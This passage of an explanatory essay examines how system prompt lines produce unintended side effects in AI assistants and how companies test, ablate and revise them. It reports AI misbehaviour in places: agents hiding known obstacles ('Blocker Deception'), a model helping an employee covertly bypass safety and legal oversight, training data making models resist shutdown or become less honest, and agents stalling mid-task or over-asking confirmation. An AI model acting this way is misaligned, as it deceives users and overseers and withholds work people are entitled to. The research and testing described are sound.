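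That might explain why the length of a real instruction file made no detectable difference to compliance in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026). McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions with a rule to begin every new or changed function with a particular comment. In the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule for 60.0 percent of functions when the file had 25 lines and for 64.0 percent when it had 500. Most of the extra lines probably had little bearing on any given function. Compliance varied far more by task, from 45.1 to 84.4 percent. McMillan checked only this one easy rule, so the longer file could still have made Claude neglect other rules or write worse code.

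### Conflicting instructions

McMillan also tested a contradictory instruction in a second file, which told Claude never to put such comments inside functions. Compliance with the original rule was 63.7 percent without the prohibition and 64.1 percent with it. The original rule was specific and came with a reason, an internal audit, whereas the prohibition was general advice on clean code. Two equally specific rules might have produced a different result.

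Models often don't mention that instructions conflict. In *ConInstruct* (2025), GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-32B usually answered without mentioning the conflict, although they may have been able to detect it. Claude models acknowledged conflicts more often as the number of conflicts grew, but they also left many unmentioned. A prompt's author who reads only the answers may therefore never learn that two lines conflict.

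Models handle conflicting instructions much better when the instructions have different ranks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 97 percent on *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tests conflicts such as those between a system prompt and a user. That skill doesn't help a model choose between two lines of the same system prompt, which have the same rank.

### Goblins in the Codex prompt

Contradictory or overcrowded prompts are rarely intentional and more often result from accumulated hotfixes. Each addition looks small, but adding a 41st instruction to a prompt creates 40 new pairs of instructions that could affect each other.

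One such patch is a line in the prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The line, quoted in PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, instructs the model never to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to training. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the release of GPT-5.1. The company later found that the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style with its own system prompt, accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". The prompt included an instruction to use playful language but did not mention goblins. During training, however, a reward meant to encourage the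 personality had favoured answers that mentioned creatures.

The goblin mentions then spread to answers given without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks rewarded answers that mentioned goblins ended up in later training data. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. When employees tried the new model in Codex and saw more goblins in its answers, OpenAI added the line.

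The line has to work against a habit that the model already has. *Harness-IF* (2026), which tested 12 models as coding agents, found that such rules are harder to enforce. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9 percent of all rules but 78.6 percent of those that opposed models' usual behaviour, and the other 11 models also followed these rules less often. Most hotfixes are rules of this kind, which may be why the people who write them so often use "never" and long lists.

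The goblin ban also appears near instructions that could conflict with it. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* quotes a nearby instruction that the tone of the final answer "must match your personality", and OpenAI jokes that Codex is "quite nerdy". The prompt therefore calls for a personality while suppressing a habit that came from training a similar one. The ban could make Codex duller overall, or lead it to make whimsical references to wizards instead of goblins. It could even discourage mention of pandas, a programming library, though the exception for relevant creatures makes that unlikely.

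OpenAI has published a command that starts Codex without the line, so anyone can compare the two versions. A later model trained on the filtered data may not need the line, but it will stay in the prompt until somebody deletes it. "Finding the responsible line and keeping an instruction within its scope" covers how companies shorten prompts that have accumulated such lines.

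## Why authors and their tests miss the effects

A side effect usually reaches users because the prompt's author didn't predict it and the company's tests didn't detect it before release. Either prediction or broad testing could be enough by itself. A team that expected a length limit to remove warnings could test for missing warnings, and broad enough tests would detect the missing warnings even if no one had expected them.

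### How authors think about a line

People who write a line tend to picture the conversation that prompted it. The line improves that conversation, so they have little reason to picture a different one. Authors also read the line as a colleague would. A pharmacist whose manager asks for shorter answers still mentions that two medicines are dangerous together, because she knows the reason for the request. Finally, authors predict a line's effects from the meaning of its words, which was a weak guide to side effects in the style experiments.

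Developers often know that their predictions are unreliable. For *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 people who had built a median of ten prompt-based programs each. Eleven said they weren't always confident that they understood how the model would behave. One said that with people "everybody can read between the lines", but found it hard to tell in advance where a model would go wrong. Another estimated that about 80 percent of the requirements came from watching what the model did.

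One developer wanted simple explanations of code, so the prompt asked for something a sixth grader with no knowledge of programming could understand. The explanations were too wordy, though the instruction didn't mention length. They got shorter when the developer added that sixth graders don't really like reading. The connection is easy to see afterwards, since explaining code to a child takes more words, but the developer found it by reading the output.

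People with no AI background write prompts in much the same way. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt*, studied ten people who designed chatbots by writing prompts. According to Liang and colleagues, the participants revised their prompts opportunistically, didn't test them systematically and wrote overly specific prompts. The experienced developers also described their work as trial and error. Both studies are small and involved older models. They show how people revise prompts, but not how often people's predictions are wrong.

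An author who tries a new line in a few chats generalizes from those answers to all the others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people generalizing this way. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and then revised the estimate. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would trust them with, because a short interaction had made people overconfident. The study used exam-style questions and didn't involve prompt edits, but a few good answers in ordinary chats could easily make a line's author overconfident too.

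### Predicting the side effects of training and steering

The best evidence on whether people can predict side effects comes from research on training. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues built thousands of small training sets that looked ordinary but gave a model some unrelated behaviour. A model trained on one set of everyday questions and answers apologised repeatedly when criticised.

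The researchers then showed 64 of these sets to machine learning researchers, who had to choose which of eight behaviours each one caused. The analysis covers 168 predictions by the 21 participants who passed an attention check. Many sets caused several behaviours, so the paper scores the answers in two ways.

| What counted as correct | Chance | Researchers | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the data caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
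| The behaviour the data was built to cause | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The more generous scoring isn't very informative. About 67 percent of the sets made the model resist being shut down, so someone who chose that answer every time would have done slightly better than the researchers. GPT-5.6 gave that answer in most of the cases where it missed the intended behaviour. The stricter scoring gives better evidence that GPT-5.6 had a real advantage.

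These numbers probably understate how well people would predict ordinary side effects, because the search favoured data whose effects were hard to guess. But surprising effects also occur by accident. Ye and colleagues mention business-skills data that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, an effect discovered only after release.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open-weight models towards behaviours such as thoroughness or conciseness by directly changing the numbers inside them, then measured the effect on a list of 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect. The effect of one behaviour on another often differed from the reverse effect. One model disclosed more uncertainty when steered towards thoroughness, but became less thorough when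 steered towards disclosing uncertainty.

Their forecasting method used only ordinary answers from the unsteered model. From these, they estimated how activity in an earlier layer relates to activity in a later one. They used this to predict what the steering would look like by the later layer, then checked whether it pointed towards or away from each behaviour. Among the tenth of side effects predicted to be strongest, the predicted direction was right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. Predictions based on comparing written descriptions of the behaviours were almost useless, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.10 with the actual effects.

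The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour was affected, and some behaviours changed easily whatever the researchers steered. A single trade-off between elaboration and terseness accounted for about 64 percent of the variance in the effects. If prompt edits work similarly, an author could predict much of a line's side effects by asking whether it will make answers longer or shorter.

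Neither study tested prompt edits, though, so the results may not apply to system prompt lines.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used software that ran a model on thousands of prompts, looked for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompt to find the cause. It sampled 30 answers for each version. Most of the edits were to users' messages, but some were to system prompts. In one case, a model helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight, and the software traced this to a system prompt line telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". Few people would expect "honest" to contribute to a cover-up, though they might suspect "bold".

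The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a specific edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was 15 or less. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and judged the claims without running the edit. For edits to Gemma-3-27B's prompts, it correctly judged 73 percent of the true claims and 74 percent of the false ones. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well on an overall measure.

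Tools that read Gemma's internal activity didn't improve the predictions. Models also seem to have no special ability to predict their own behaviour. Two small models trained on the results of such experiments predicted their own behaviour no better than they predicted each other's. If a prompt author asks an assistant how a new line would affect it, the answer is therefore probably no more reliable than another model's prediction.

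Someone writing a line has a harder task than Opus did. Each claim named the behaviour to watch and gave its current rate, and the test left out changes between 15 and 50 points. Suppose a line strongly affects five of 100 behaviours a team could check. At Opus's rates, a model would correctly flag about four of the five, but would also flag about 25 of the other 95. The team would have to test nearly 30 behaviours to find four real effects. There might be fewer false alarms in practice, because the false claims in the study were all guesses that had seemed worth testing. Such forecasts could help a team choose which behaviours to test, but the team would still need to run the tests.

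There seems to be no published study in which people predict the side effects of a system prompt line. It is therefore unknown whether imagining how a friendly answer reads predicts those effects better than comparing word meanings does. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), an analysis of system prompts from four community collections, leaves to future work the more basic question of whether differences between prompts predict differences in behaviour at all.

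### What an evaluation suite leaves out

Evaluation suites tend to cover the fault a line is meant to fix and the risks their makers already know about. Tests of an instruction against flattery could easily miss the lower exam scores that Shapira and colleagues found. Other changes are so odd that no one would write a test for them. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* describes a model that was more likely to add marketing pitches, produce answer keys for multiple-choice questions and turn personal biographies into stories about institutions.

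A test suite can also include conversations where an effect occurs but fail to measure it. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) found that a prompt may change which evidence a model selects when checking a claim without improving its verdict. A test that measured only accuracy would miss that change. Similarly, the chef entry in the job-evaluation experiment raised match scores without changing any recommendations.

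Results from one model or version of a product may not apply to another. The same reminder to be concise shortened Gemini's answers far more than GPT-5's. One developer told Liang and colleagues that a minor change of model version "broke almost everything", and another saw a prompt behave differently in a graphical interface than in the developer interface. Staff who test a line on an internal build with different tools or instructions may therefore miss effects that customers see. Staff also ask different questions from customers. Three of the developers said their prompts worked worse for culturally diverse users after launch.

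Some effects appear only under rare conditions. If one conversation in 1,000 is a hostile thread like those in which Grok posted antisemitic replies, a random sample of 500 conversations has a 39 percent chance of including at least one. A team would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance. A handwritten test suite may contain none, however large it is.

Many teams test far fewer cases. One developer checked three or four examples by hand, then ran 50 to 100 once a proper test was ready. Another saved money by testing small changes in batches. An improvement from one change in a batch can hide harm from another. Testing changes separately can miss harm that they cause together. OpenAI blames GPT-4o's flattery on changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

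### How many tests a small effect requires

Anthropic's weeks of clean tests before it released Claude Code's word limits are less surprising in light of the numbers needed to detect a small drop. Take an assistant that completes 70 percent of its tasks without a new line and 67 percent with it. By convention, a test should have at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop of the expected size, which statisticians call 80 percent power. If each version of the prompt gets its own random sample of tasks, the number needed per version is

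*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. For this drop,

*n* = 7.85 × (0.2100 + 0.2211) / 0.0009 ≈ 3,760

The team can save most of this work by running the same tasks on both versions. Tasks that both versions pass, or both fail, then tell the team nothing about the difference, and only the rest matter. If outcomes differ on 10 percent of tasks, a 3-point drop means that 6.5 percent succeed only without the line and 3.5 percent only with it. The number needed is then

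*n* ≈ 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.0009 ≈ 870

With 100 shared tasks and the same 10 percent, the team could reliably detect only a drop of about 9 points. A smaller drop can still matter, because at a million tasks a day, a 3-point drop causes 30,000 extra failures daily.

Scoring errors make the problem worse. One developer estimated that the AI judge was at fault in about 10 percent of failed test cases. If a judge misclassified 10 percent of all results at random, the 3-point drop would look like 2.4 points, and the requirement for separate samples would rise from 3,760 to about 6,200.

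Looking for unexpected effects also means checking many behaviours at once. A team that checks 20 behaviours, none of which has changed, has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A simple remedy is to divide the 5 percent threshold by 20, so that each behaviour has a 0.25 percent chance of a false alarm. But this raises the number of shared tasks needed from 870 to about 1,660. If the team keeps the old sample, it will miss more real effects. Ong and colleagues used a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the effects it flags. They still collected roughly 1,900 answers for each behaviour they steered, and had a model score every answer on all 67 behaviours.

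### Haste and weak review

A less forgiving explanation is that many side effects are foreseeable, but companies miss them because they rush or don't review edits properly. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this. It examined 1,262 edited prompts in 243 open-source projects and found that developers added material more than three times as often as they removed it. Only 204 of the 931 notes accompanying the edits mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Tweak prompts". Reviewers can hardly judge an edit's side effects if they don't know its purpose.

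One prompt asked for chapters of "a meaningful length and not short", then added "Keep it short!" Anyone who read the whole prompt could have caught the contradiction. But the researchers confirmed only 15 such inconsistencies, in about 1 percent of the edited prompts, although their initial search software may have missed some.

Testing was also scarce. Of 101 projects with documented prompt changes, only seven had tests or example inputs that the researchers could run. The change worked as intended in four of the seven, had no effect in two, and led the model to add unrequested content in one. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often edits go wrong.

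Large companies can also be hasty. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents several changes to Grok's prompt within one week of July 2025. On 12 July, the day xAI published its explanation of the antisemitic posts, it added a line that included "You're okay with vulgarity". xAI had only four days after the outbreak to consider and test this line, which dealt with a closely related subject. *Configuration, Not Conscience* recommends treating system prompts more like software by keeping a record of versions, repeating tests after each edit and automatically checking for contradictions.

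Careful reading has limits, however. In *PolicyPad* (2025), experts drafting rules for a model asked for a way to link each edit to changes in the model's behaviour, so they evidently didn't think reading the rules was enough. Two of the lines xAI blamed were under "Formatting", where a reviewer would be unlikely to look for political problems. Anthropic tested its word limits for weeks, so haste probably doesn't explain that failure, although its tests may have been too narrow.

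Reviewers can probably foresee the general direction of many effects. Most people would guess that an instruction to keep answers short will remove some useful detail, but they would find it much harder to guess how much detail a particular model will leave out, or whether the instruction will also make a coding agent worse at its job. Effects also seem more foreseeable in hindsight than they were, because a reviewer who listed everything that might go wrong would include many effects that never occurred. To test foresight fairly, researchers would give reviewers an instruction and plenty of time, ask them to rank its likely side effects, and compare their lists with measurements on several models.

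Failing to predict a side effect is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, but not comparing answers with and without the line is stronger evidence, at least for a large company. Karvonen and colleagues typically tried 10 to 15 edits per investigation, and spent about two dollars per investigation on the model that ran the experiments. Even thousands of comparisons would cost little relative to the harm a bad line can do across millions of conversations.

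## Finding the responsible line and keeping an instruction within its scope

When users report a fault in an assistant, the company has to work out whether a line in the system prompt is causing it and, if so, which one. The usual method, ablation, requires conversations in which the fault appears, and these can be hard to get. In spring 2026, Anthropic at first could not reproduce the problems that Claude Code users were reporting. Three changes had affected different groups of users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible.

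### Ablation step by step

A team with such examples can proceed as follows:

1. Fix everything except the prompt, including the model version, the tools, the settings and the set of conversations. The set should contain ordinary conversations as well as ones that show the fault.
2. Run the full prompt several times on every conversation. The differences between these runs show how much results vary by chance.
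3. Remove one line, leave the rest alone, and run the same conversations the same number of times.
4. Compare each conversation with itself, with and without the line, and average the differences.
5. Put the line back and repeat the process with the next one.
6. Correct for the number of comparisons, then confirm any effect on fresh conversations.

The correction makes small effects expensive to find. In the example in "Why authors and their tests miss the effects", a team needed about 870 shared tasks to detect a 3-point drop. A team that removes each of 40 lines in turn makes 40 comparisons. Dividing the 5 percent threshold by 40 raises the requirement to about 1,840 tasks for each version of the prompt:

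41 versions × 1,840 tasks ≈ 75,000 runs

Large effects take far fewer conversations to detect. If a line raises the rate of some fault from 2 to 20 percent, fewer than 100 conversations per version are enough, even with the correction. A sensible team would therefore screen all 40 lines on a small sample and run the long tests only on the few that look suspicious or that it already has reason to doubt.

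Removing a line also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it. A team can check whether this matters by replacing the line with a neutral sentence of similar length.

### When removing a line changes nothing

Ablation can clear a line that is guilty. Suppose a prompt contains both "Keep answers short" and "Leave out unnecessary caveats", and either is enough to make the assistant omit warnings about medicines. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

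| Lines in the prompt | Answers missing a needed warning |
|---|---|
| Both | 20% |
| Only "Keep answers short" | 20% |
| Only "Leave out unnecessary caveats" | 20% |
| Neither | 2% |

Removing either line leaves the rate at 20 percent, so a team that tested them by removing one at a time would conclude that both were harmless. Useful lines can look unnecessary for the same reason. If two lines each stop a coding agent from deleting files without permission, removing only one makes no difference, and a team tidying the prompt might delete both.

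Several methods can find such pairs. The table gives their cost for a prompt of 40 lines.

| Method | Versions to test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one line at a time | 41 | Lines that can each cause the fault alone |
| Remove ten groups of related lines | 11 | Such lines when they are in different groups |
| Add each line alone to a bare prompt | 41 | Lines that cause the fault only together |
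| Rebuild the prompt line by line | 41, in sequence | Small effects that add up |
| Test random halves of the prompt | About 100 | Effects that appear only in the full prompt |
| Remove every single line and every pair | 821 | Causes spread over three or more lines |

Removing lines in groups takes the least work, and it works well if the team groups lines by their likely effect. In the example, both lines make answers shorter, so they would probably be grouped together. The prompt's own headings might separate them, with one under "Tone" and the other under "Safety".

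Adding lines one at a time to a bare prompt would also expose both, since each alone raises the rate to 20 percent. But suppose a fault appears whenever any two of three lines are present. No line causes it alone, and removing one from the full prompt leaves the other two, so neither adding nor removing single lines would identify the cause.

To rebuild a prompt, the team starts with the bare version, adds one line at a time and leaves out any line that brings the fault back. This works for all the patterns above if the effect is large. If the bare prompt already shows the fault, the cause is probably the model or another part of the product. But each test has to wait for the previous one, and 20 lines that each lower the score by half a point could all pass.

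Random halves avoid the wait. The team flips a coin for each line to decide whether to include it, and repeats this for about 100 versions. In the example, half of the prompts without "Keep answers short" still contain the other line, so their average rate of missing warnings is

½ × 20% + ½ × 2% = 11%

Prompts that include "Keep answers short" average 20 percent. The 9-point gap reveals the effect of a line that had seemed harmless when removed alone. Because the estimate pools all the versions, each one needs fewer conversations. Users never encounter these partial prompts, however, so the team should confirm the result by removing the suspected lines from the real prompt.

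### Comparing answers without a fixed list of tests

All these methods measure only what the team has decided to score. In Willison's (2026) interview *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Anthropic's Cat Wu mentioned two habits of Claude Code that annoy its users. It tells them it's time to go to sleep, and it stops after two parts of a five-part task to ask whether to continue. Neither habit may have anything to do with a line in the prompt, but a team would be unlikely to test for advice about sleep before users complained.

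An open-ended comparison, the method that detected personas in answers on unrelated subjects, can find changes like these. One model describes how answers written with the line differ from answers written without it, and another checks each description on new answers. The check is essential because a model asked to describe differences will find some even between two runs of the same prompt.

Each batch should cover a single subject. Suppose a line changes half of all answers to medical questions, which make up 2 percent of traffic, so that it changes 1 percent of all answers. A random batch of 20 pairs would have an 18 percent chance of containing at least one changed answer, and a single odd answer doesn't look like a pattern. A batch of 20 medical questions would contain about ten changed answers.

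Open-ended comparison is better for finding possible side effects of a line than for deciding whether to keep it. It may turn up a dozen real differences, most of them trivial, and someone still has to judge which ones matter and measure those properly.

### Anthropic's controls on prompt changes

When it removed Claude Code's word limits in April 2026, Anthropic announced several new controls:

- It would run a broad suite of tests, separately for each model, for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.
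- It would continue ablations, and it had built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- Developers would restrict a change meant for one model to that model.
- Any change that might make the model less capable would get a wider set of tests, a gradual rollout and a soak period, meaning time in limited use before full release.
- More of its staff would use the exact version of Claude Code that customers have.

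The wider tests would probably have prevented the April mistake, because one evaluation showed the drop once Anthropic ran it. Restricting the line to Opus 4.7 would have protected users of the older models but not users of Opus 4.7. The soak period and gradual rollout depend on someone recognizing that a change might affect ability. Anthropic would surely recognize that risk in a length limit now, but the next harmful line may also look like a matter of style.

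A gradual rollout limits the damage from a harmful line that passes every test. In the earlier example of a million tasks a day, a 3-point drop would cause 300 extra failures daily instead of 30,000 if only 1 percent of tasks used the new prompt. Those 10,000 tasks also exceed the 3,760 per group needed to detect the drop, so the team could find it within a day if the product records whether tasks succeed. If the team has only user complaints, detection could take much longer. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the early reports from normal variation in feedback.

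There is some evidence that Anthropic is using the controls, but none that the controls have caught a harmful line. In July, Wu told Willison that the Claude Code team did not have complete confidence that a change to the prompt improved the product. The team starts with outside tests it trusts and adds a larger internal set, and both mainly measure whether Claude completes well-defined coding tasks. It was still building tests for behaviour that affects how users feel. The system prompt now has an owner who must approve every change, and different models get different prompts.

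Anthropic could test the controls by reintroducing known mistakes. For example, the tests should flag a trial version of the prompt that restores the 25-word limit. The company already does something similar with its automated code reviewer, which has to catch the code changes that caused past incidents. A failure would be more informative than a pass, which would show only that the tests can catch old mistakes.

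Controls on prompt edits can also miss instructions that reach the model another way. Two months after xAI promised to review prompt edits, a code change restored Grok's retired instructions. A company should therefore test the full text the model receives, even if nobody has edited the prompt.

### Conditions and reasons

Once a company finds the responsible line, it has to decide whether to narrow, reword, move or delete it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish advice on this, but they rarely include a test in which only the wording changed.

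The most direct way to narrow a line is to state when it applies. Wu told Willison that the Claude Code team reviewed its prompt and found instructions that were right only about 90 percent of the time. One was to always verify changes to the user interface, which makes sense for a redesigned page but wastes time on a quick fix to one phrase. The team replaced this with an explanation that testing the server usually won't reveal what users experience, and a request that Claude run the app after larger changes. Wu then criticized the new version too, because it leaves "larger" undefined.

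She recommends asking how a well-intentioned person might misread an instruction, and softening it until it's accurate in every conversation. This should catch many scope errors before release. It won't catch effects on linked traits, since "Please be friendly" can be appropriate in every conversation and still make answers less professional.

A condition also helps only if the model applies it correctly. In the experiments on stored preferences, reminders to be selective helped on one benchmark and hurt on another. "If the user is under 18" is a safer condition than "if the topic is sensitive" when the product already has the user's age.

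Including the reason for a line may help the model handle cases the author didn't list. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes a reason for its ban on "honestly", which should make Claude less likely to apply the ban to a novelist's dialogue.

Breunig compares the Fable 5 and 5.1 prompts, and the revisions go in different directions:

| Subject | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lists in reports and explanations | None unless the person asks for a list or ranking | Allowed when the content has enough parts for lists to help |
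| Personal or emotional chats | Prose in ordinary conversation unless the person asks for a list | No formatting, because it makes the chat feel formal |
| Web searches | One for a simple fact, three to five for a medium task, five to ten for deeper research | As many as a good answer needs |
| Financial details about the user | A short list of sensitive kinds | A longer list, with exceptions for rent, bills and savings goals |

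The old formatting rules also conflicted. One paragraph allowed lists when they were essential for clarity, and another banned them in reports and explanations, where they are most likely to be essential. The new version removes the conflict and limits the strict rule to personal chats.

The revision loosened the ban, added a condition and gave a reason all at once, so even a clear improvement in Claude's writing wouldn't show which change had helped. A test could add the changes one at a time. The reason given for an instruction can also affect responses the instruction wasn't meant to cover. For example, a model that has learned that formatting feels cold might write a grieving person's list of funeral arrangements as one dense paragraph.

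The longer rule on financial details shows that Anthropic doesn't always replace explicit rules with judgement. Whether a monthly rent payment counts as sensitive depends partly on company policy, which a model can't work out from general good sense. The right number of searches, by contrast, depends on the question, so a fixed number will often be wrong.

### Prohibitions and emphatic wording

Shihipar told Willison that "do not do this" is a very strong impulse for Claude. This becomes a problem when a later instruction conflicts with it, such as when the system prompt forbids something the user asks for. In its own staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic found requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but had to think harder to do so. Anthropic's solution was to use fewer hard limits and give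 the model more information about its situation.

Replacing a ban with a description of good work avoids some of these clashes. For example, Claude Code's limit on comments became an instruction to match the surrounding code, as described in "Telling an assistant to keep answers short". A description can still be wrong, since Claude might leave a difficult calculation unexplained in a project that has no comments.

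Anthropic's staff base their view on internal tests, but they haven't published results that isolate the effect of prohibitions. Their claim is plausible for recent Claude models but may not hold for others. Anthropic also still uses some prohibitions. Both Fable prompts include a rule that Claude never uses bullet points when declining a task, and the rule comes with a reason. For skills, which are instructions that Claude Code loads when a task needs them, Anthropic advises against too many constraints except in highly important areas. That exception is sensible, because a softer version of "Never delete files without permission" would let the model decide when it didn't need permission.

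OpenAI's recent advice also combines prohibitions with descriptions of what to do. TechFeed, a Japanese-language technology site, quotes a recommended instruction for GPT-6 Astra to avoid made-up compound terms and use simple verbs and prepositions instead. Another instruction sets a condition, allowing lists only for information that is parallel, sequential or easier to compare in a list.

Another recommendation looks riskier. GPT-6 Astra asks for confirmation more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI suggests telling it to treat phrases such as "can you" and "I want to" as requests to act. Most people who type "Can you fix this test?" want the test fixed, but someone who asks "Can you recover a branch after deleting it?" may only want to know whether it's possible. An agent that follows the line literally might start changing the project anyway. By Wu's standard, the line needs an exception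 for questions that only ask for information.

### Moving a rule out of the prompt

Software can sometimes include a line only in the conversations it is meant for, so that it can't affect answers in the others. Claude Code, for example, selects a prompt for each model. This works for any condition a program can check reliably, such as the product, the user's language or the type of file.

Anthropic has also moved Claude Code's instructions on verification and code review into skills, and its instructions on using tools into the descriptions of those tools. Claude has to look up the full descriptions of some tools before using them. Instructions on reviewing code are therefore absent when a user only wants to rename a file. The risk is now that Claude will fail to load instructions it needs.

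Some rules can be built into a tool's design. Anthropic gives the example of a to-do list whose items can be only "pending", "in_progress" or "completed", so Claude can tell how to use the list without a separate explanation. Wu told Willison that a dedicated editing tool lets the product detect with certainty that Claude is changing a file, so the product can ask the user to approve the change. A prompt line saying "Ask before editing files" would not make that detection certain.

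When a rule needs judgement, a separate model can apply it. Claude Code's auto mode uses a Sonnet model to check actions against the conversation before Claude carries them out. If the user has said not to push code to GitHub and Claude tries to, the checker can block the push, though Wu says it doesn't catch everything. This resembles the separate decision call that reduced misplaced preferences, except that the checker judges an action Claude has already proposed.

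Code is a poor substitute for a prompt instruction when the rule concerns the quality of an answer. A program could enforce a 100-word limit by cutting off the reply, but the user would lose whatever came last, which might be a warning. A program also can't easily check that an answer is warm but doesn't flatter the user.

### Deleting lines

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had removed over 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Older models still get the full prompt.

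This is good evidence that newer models don't need most of the old text to complete coding tasks, but weaker evidence that the text had no useful effects. Some of the deleted constraints were there to prevent rare disasters such as deleting files, and coding tests may contain few situations in which that could happen. If a fault never occurs in *n* independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could be about 3 in 1,000, far too high for a fault that destroys someone's work.

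In its advice for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent in a sample of internal tests of coding agents. They also reduced tokens by 41 to 66 percent and cost by 33 to 67 percent. These results are the strongest measured support here for deleting instructions. But they come from a sample of whole configurations, so we can't tell which deletions helped, and they don't cover ordinary conversation.

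OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that earlier models needed detailed directions to stay on track, but that with GPT-5.5 the same directions can add noise, restrict how the model looks for a solution or make its answers mechanical. If so, the same line can have a different effect when a company changes the model, and it is worth repeating the ablations with each new one. Willison points out that short prompts are less suitable for products that also use cheaper models, which may lack the judgement to manage without detailed rules.

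Deleting an instruction requires the same tests as adding one. Between Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic removed a paragraph telling Claude not to encourage people to keep talking to it or to thank them merely for getting in touch. Breunig suggests that the paragraph may have made conversations end too abruptly or, less charitably, led people to use Claude less. Anthropic may also have trained the behaviour into the model. Whatever the reason, testing the deletion means checking whether Claude now encourages lonely users to rely on it, which no coding evaluation would reveal.

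### A line about reporting obstacles

Some problems may be worth fixing with a line in the system prompt. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An agent might fail to mention that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI calls this fault "Blocker Deception" and has a section on it in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

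A line telling the model to report anything that blocked its work would have advantages over the lines that caused trouble elsewhere. It would apply to a recognizable event, it would call for adding information rather than withholding it, and applying it too widely would often produce only an unnecessary sentence. The fault is serious enough to justify that risk, since a user who doesn't know about the missing file may rely on unfinished work.

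If the agent omits fewer problems from its reports, that would show only that the line worked in its target conversations. To look for side effects, a tester would also need to run tasks with no obstacle and check whether the agent exaggerates minor difficulties or gives up sooner because reporting a problem has become an acceptable way to finish. If the prompt also tells the agent to act without asking for confirmation, the tester should try each instruction alone and both together, because an agent urged to keep going may consider fewer setbacks worth mentioning.
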